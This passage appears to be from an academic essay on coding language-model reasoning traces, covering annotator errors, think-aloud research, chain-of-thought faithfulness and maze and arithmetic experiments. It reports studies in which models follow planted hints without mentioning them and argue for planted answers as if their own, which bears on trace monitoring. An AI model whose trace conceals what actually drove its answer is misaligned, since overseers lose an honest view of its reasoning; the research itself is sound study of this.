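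The correction works only if the annotator makes errors at the same rates on the new text. For Qwen3-32B with its reasoning off, GPT-5 recorded 3.4 percent Verify on the olympiad problems, and the formula gives a share slightly below zero. Either the model did almost no checking, or GPT-5 makes fewer false-positive errors on plain solutions. The second is at least partly true, since GPT-5 recorded no Verify for the same model on the grade-school problems. The change in error rates is clearer for GPT-4.1, which labeled too few sentences Verify on the olympiad traces but too many on the SAT test sentences, 28.4 percent when the true share was 20.3 percent. Correcting one study's results with error rates from the other would therefore make them worse.

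Baumann and colleagues found that the standard correction methods brought false positives down to the expected level but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. In their tests, 100 human labels alone, with an error rate of about 10 percent, often protected better against false positives than any combination with model labels. But such a small sample will miss many real differences, and even 1,000 human labels left an overall risk of error of about 20 percent.

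A modest sample of human labels would be enough to detect the largest contrasts in trace studies. If people labeled 400 sentences from Qwen3-32B with its reasoning on and 400 with it off, drawn from many different traces, they could easily distinguish Verify shares of 10.5 and 3.4 percent. A sample of that size would be too small to distinguish DeepSeek-R1 from Phi-4-Reasoning.

A test of the annotation should use sentences from models and problems that weren't used to write the guidebook or choose the annotator. The olympiad gold set covers the 15 main models but apparently not the three trained to write less, and GPT-5 might miss more of those models' checks because their writing is terse. Hand-labeling a few hundred sentences from L1 and from the original model would show whether L1 really checks less or its checks are just worded less clearly.

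## Whether a coded trace shows the process that produced the answer

Two coders can agree on every label in a text even if the text gives a false account of how its author reached the answer. Psychologists argued about this problem long before anyone coded a model's trace, and part of their argument applies to models.

### The debate over people's reports

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which people were unaware of what had influenced them, or even that they had changed. In one, participants wrote an essay against their own views and shifted toward the position they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion and seemed not to notice any change. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behavior using general theories about what causes what. Such explanations are correct when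 the real cause is obvious and plausible, but only because the theory happens to fit.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that these inaccurate reports came from asking people about things they had never attended to, so they had to guess. In their theory, people who think aloud put into words what they hold in short-term memory, which has room for about four items. For example, someone multiplying 17 by 45 can report the intermediate result 315 because they have to keep it in mind, but someone adding 3 and 4 can report only the 7, which comes straight from long-term memory. Practice also makes steps automatic, so people can no longer report them. Asking people for explanations is riskier than asking them to think aloud, because it directs their attention to things they would otherwise have ignored and so can change their thinking.

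They also ranked kinds of evidence. A person who answers "yes" when asked whether they used a certain subgoal could be guessing, so the evidence is stronger if the person says, unprompted, "I was first trying to get X".

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested part of this theory in a meta-analysis of 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who verbalized with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance (r = −0.03), while describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. Both tended to slow people down. The Game of 24 players, who did about as well aloud as in silence, fit this pattern. But the result shows only that thinking aloud leaves performance intact, and a person could perform equally well while leaving half of the steps unspoken.

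The two positions conflict less than they seem to. To draw a problem behavior graph, an analyst needs to know that S3 concluded that R is odd, and S3 had to keep that conclusion in mind to use it. The analyst doesn't need S3's opinion about why column 2 seemed worth trying, the kind of report that Nisbett and Wilson distrusted.

### Which conditions apply to a model

Ericsson and Simon's theory depends on a small working memory that supplies both thought and speech, and a language model has no equivalent. For each new token, the model can use the whole text so far and thousands of internal numbers for every earlier token. The token it writes preserves very little of this, so we can't assume that a trace mentions whatever mattered most at that moment. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* suggests that the lack of a working-memory limit is one reason the model's imitations of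 students were too coherent.

A second condition is that speech should be a by-product of the task. Traces don't meet it, but this is partly an advantage. Because the trace feeds into everything the model writes later, the model can use a written 315 as a person uses a remembered one. Resampling has shown that removing certain sentences changes the answer, whereas erasing a tape recording wouldn't change what the speaker did. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes traces that take part in the computation from traces that justify an answer afterwards, and cautions that even the first kind may leave out some of the reasoning.

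Automatic steps have a close counterpart in models. A model runs its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, and what it works out there doesn't have to appear in the text. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a model that answers without a written chain can recover the benefit of one only on tasks whose steps can run in parallel. When each step needs the result of the one before, a long enough task requires a written chain. *Ceiling of a Task* also notes that a written chain can still have gaps that hide a series of steps, and that nobody can check such a gap without redoing the work. A coder gives a sentence one label whether it reports the result of one hidden operation or 20.

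Training can also change how a trace presents the same behavior. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, compared training stages of OLMo-3, an open model, on questions with a wrong answer planted in the prompt. After training on worked examples, the model often derived the right answer, noticed the conflict and wrote that it was giving in to the planted one. After the next stage, which used pairs of better and worse responses, it gave in less often, but when it did, it tended to argue for the planted answer and present it as its own idea. A coder could label that argument Analyze and Implement without seeing any sign that the conclusion came first. These descriptions come from reading transcripts of a single model family, so other training methods may have different effects.

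### Hints that go unmentioned

Planting a hint gives researchers a known cause to look for in the trace. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and again with each of six hints toward a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on the hint.

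The five hints given in words produced 10,276 switches, and in 69.7 percent of them the trace included an acknowledgment of the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 79.4 percent when the hint came from unauthorized access to the answer key and 35.5 percent when the hint was based on the earlier conversation.

These rates depend heavily on the judge. A second method, which searched for key phrases before asking other models about unclear cases, gave 82.6 percent overall. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 53.9 and 97.3 percent, probably because a trace can mention the professor without admitting to following the advice. Young also counted every switch to the hinted answer as an effect of the hint, although models would presumably have made some of those switches without it. The figures are good evidence that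 traces often omit a real influence, but the exact rate is uncertain.

In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5 percent of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the final answers. Coding the trace is therefore much better than coding the answer, even if the trace is incomplete.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an omission makes a trace incomplete, not necessarily false. Their main tests used three small models without special reasoning training, and they report that the findings extend to larger models and to reasoning models. By the hint test, at least 80 percent of the small models' relevant traces were unfaithful. Yet replacing these traces with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 percent. Zaman and Srivastava also report that a hint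 can affect the answer through a trace that never mentions it. Macar and colleagues describe one way this could happen, in which the hint slightly biases many sentences and the effect builds up.

Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is weaker. They sampled many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

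Here n is the number of traces that switch to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the professor hint, one model, gemma-3-4b, scored nearly 0.9 at k = 16. The researchers take such increases as a sign that the traces were merely incomplete. But if only 13 of 100 traces mention the hint, the score at k = 16 is 0.91, even though a coder who reads one trace has an 87 percent chance of finding no mention of it. For two other kinds of hint, extra samples hardly raised the score.

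When a trace doesn't mention a hint that the model used, the coder mostly misses the reasons for the model's moves. The trace might contain a sound sequence of states and operations but not show that the model tried it because of a hint in the prompt. Similarly, people can report what they know more reliably than why they did something.

### Models trained on the wrong traces

A more serious challenge comes from models that write a search unrelated to the problem and still answer correctly. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells it could explore next. It always picks the cell with the lowest value of

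f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h estimates the number still needed to reach the goal. The trace records each cell that the algorithm adds to the list ("create") and each cell it finishes with ("close").

A program can check such a trace by carrying out its operations. It rejects the trace if, for example, the model explores a wall, closes a cell that isn't on the list or gives a path that doesn't follow from the search. This is a strict test of whether the text records a legal search of the given maze.

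The researchers also trained models on swapped data, which paired each maze and its correct path with the trace from a different maze. The table shows results on new mazes of the same kind as the training mazes.

| Mazes | Training traces | Correct paths (%) | Valid traces among correct paths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0 | – |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 97.7 |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3 | 0 |
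| With loops | Correct | 56.2 | 81.1 |
| With loops | Swapped | 89.1 | 0 |

The swapped traces helped at least as much as the correct ones, although none of them described a valid search of the maze. After further training that rewarded correct paths, one model's accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the validity of its traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. That model had been trained on correct traces of mazes with loops. For mazes without loops, validity stayed at about 98 percent. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports a similar result in question answering, where fine-tuning a model on incorrect traces with correct answers worked better than fine-tuning on correct traces.

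The results differ for arithmetic. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial word problems whose quantities depend on one another, so that a program can check every step. The training problems needed at most 15 operations. The researchers tried swapped traces, no traces, and traces with the tokens of the opening sentences scrambled. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

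| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |

A model trained on swapped traces answered 82 percent of the familiar problems, fewer than a model with no trace. On the longest problems, both scored close to the 15 percent that a program would get by always answering zero. The content of the trace clearly mattered here, but it didn't have to be readable throughout, since scrambling the opening sentences of each trace did no harm at the 10 percent level. It is unclear why irrelevant traces helped so much with mazes and not at all with arithmetic.

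Even models trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones before a correct answer. This happened in 0.5 percent of correct answers at 15 operations and 31.6 percent at 23. About half of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations contained no faulty arithmetic or undefined names, and the program found their errors only by comparing them with the problem. However, the check is strict enough to reject a step that uses the wrong quantity even if that quantity happens to have the right value.

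Puduppully and colleagues also tested whether their models were really planning. The models rarely calculated anything that wasn't needed to answer the question, which earlier researchers had taken as evidence of planning. But in the training problems, the question was always about the last quantity in the chain. When the researchers asked about an earlier quantity instead, the share of correct traces with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4 to 3.7 percent, and from 1.3 to 9.6 percent in problems with more irrelevant information. Most of the extra steps led toward the quantity in the original question. The increase is small, but it shows that a model can appear to select steps for a purpose when it is partly following a pattern learned in training.

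All of these models were small and trained for one task, except in a check by Valmeekam and colleagues, where an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave largely similar results. The experiments show that correct answers and search-like wording don't establish that a model searched, but not that DeepSeek-R1's traces are irrelevant to its answers.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

If a model can't do a calculation without writing, the text has to contain at least part of the work. Dhoot and colleagues tested this on 11 recent models, repeating an experiment that other researchers had designed for Google's Gemini models. A simple hint stated a wrong answer, and a complex one gave a rule from which the model had to calculate it. For each model, they measured

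unmentioned effect = share of cases in which the model follows the hint without mentioning it − share in which it picks that answer with no hint

For GPT-5.5, this was 0.38 with simple hints and 0.05 with complex ones. For most of the models, silent use of complex hints fell close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but almost always mentioned them. The experiment supports the idea that hard calculations leave traces in the text. However, a model may also ignore a complex hint because it can't work the hint out, or because it is less willing to follow the hint after reasoning about it.

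The researchers also measured how much each model needed to write to work out a hint:

necessity = accuracy with a trace − accuracy when answering immediately

For hints that required multiplying large numbers, necessity was at most 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.8, between 0.44 and 0.56 for GPT-5.5, and high for most of the other models. How hard a task is therefore depends on the model. If one model can solve a Game of 24 puzzle at once and another can't, the same trace could present a solution the first model already knew but be how the second model found it. The models also tended to write out their reasoning when they didn't need to, so a long trace doesn't prove that the reasoning was necessary.

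Researchers can make a similar mistake when they interpret a search that never appears as text. Earlier work had argued that models that replace written steps with internal vectors solve logic problems by exploring several branches at once. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested small models of this kind on two sets of logic problems. The models almost always gave the same answers without the vectors, so any search in those vectors can't have been necessary.

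On the same logic problems, comparable models that wrote out their steps needed 47 to 98 percent of those steps. This is evidence that the written steps matter, but the models may have relied on them partly because they had learned to, even where the task didn't require it. The researchers also trained models that could either write steps or answer immediately. On one of the two sets of logic problems, GPT-2 Small was 6 to 7 percentage points more accurate when it answered immediately, but on arithmetic word problems, written steps improved accuracy by 9 to 30 points.

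### Telling a search from an imitation

Later steps should depend on the states written earlier if a trace records a search, but not if it only imitates the wording of one. To test this with the constructed Game of 24 trace, a researcher could change sentence 5 to "8 − 8 = 0, which leaves 0, 4, 7" and let the model continue. A model that works from the written state would try combinations of these numbers, or go back because they can't make 24. If the model instead wrote "7 − 1 = 6", the 1 must have come from somewhere other than the edited text.

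Evaluation should also affect the next move. If the puzzle contained only 4, 8 and 8, the first attempt, 8 × 4 − 8, would solve it. A model that judges its results should then stop, perhaps after checking the solution, while one that has only learned to write "Wait" after a first attempt would abandon it. Qwen3-8B's record is mixed. In the Game of 24 it typically abandoned viable branches without judging its latest idea, so many of these moves don't seem to follow from a written evaluation.

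Finally, each return should lead to an identifiable state. After "Let me go back to the start", the solver should again have only 4, 7, 8 and 8. A trace that continues with "24 − 7 = 17" still uses 7 and 24, despite the stated return. The constructed trace passes this test because sentence 5 uses both of the original 8s.

The codings differ in how much of this they can test:

| | Label sequence | Tree based on wording | State graph |
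|---|---|---|---|
| Later steps depend on earlier states | Can't test it, because it records no states | Gives the annotating model's opinion of what a step builds on | Tests whether each step is possible from the recorded state |
| Evaluation changes the next move | Shows how often a change of activity follows a check | Can show whether a new branch follows a check | Also shows whether the evaluation was right, if the rules allow this to be calculated |
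| Returns lead to identifiable states | Can't test it | Guesses the starting point of the new branch | Tests whether the material at that state is available again |

A coder who labeled "create" as exploring and "close" as finishing would find much the same pattern in correct and swapped maze traces. A tree drawn from the wording alone could have plausible branches in both. Checking a state graph against the actual maze would expose the swapped trace at the first step that explored a wall or an unreachable cell.

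A valid state graph shows that the written steps are consistent with one another and with the problem, but not that the model used them. The maze results give reason for doubt, because models did as well without valid traces as with them. To find out whether the model used the steps, a researcher has to combine the graph with an intervention, the simplest of which is to make the model answer immediately. If the model already gives the solution, it didn't need the search in its trace to reach that solution.

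If the model does need its trace, editing a state and following the consequences is more informative than deleting a sentence, because an edited state gives a specific prediction about the next operation. Naturally occurring errors provide a weaker version of the same test. In the Game of 24, Qwen3-8B's wrong answers depended on impermissible steps far more often than its correct answers did. This suggests that errors in the written states carry over into the answer, as they should if the model is working from those states.

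For olympiad problems, a researcher could still edit an intermediate result and see whether the model uses the new value. A return to an earlier state would be harder to test, because coders would first have to agree on which assumptions and results belong to that state.
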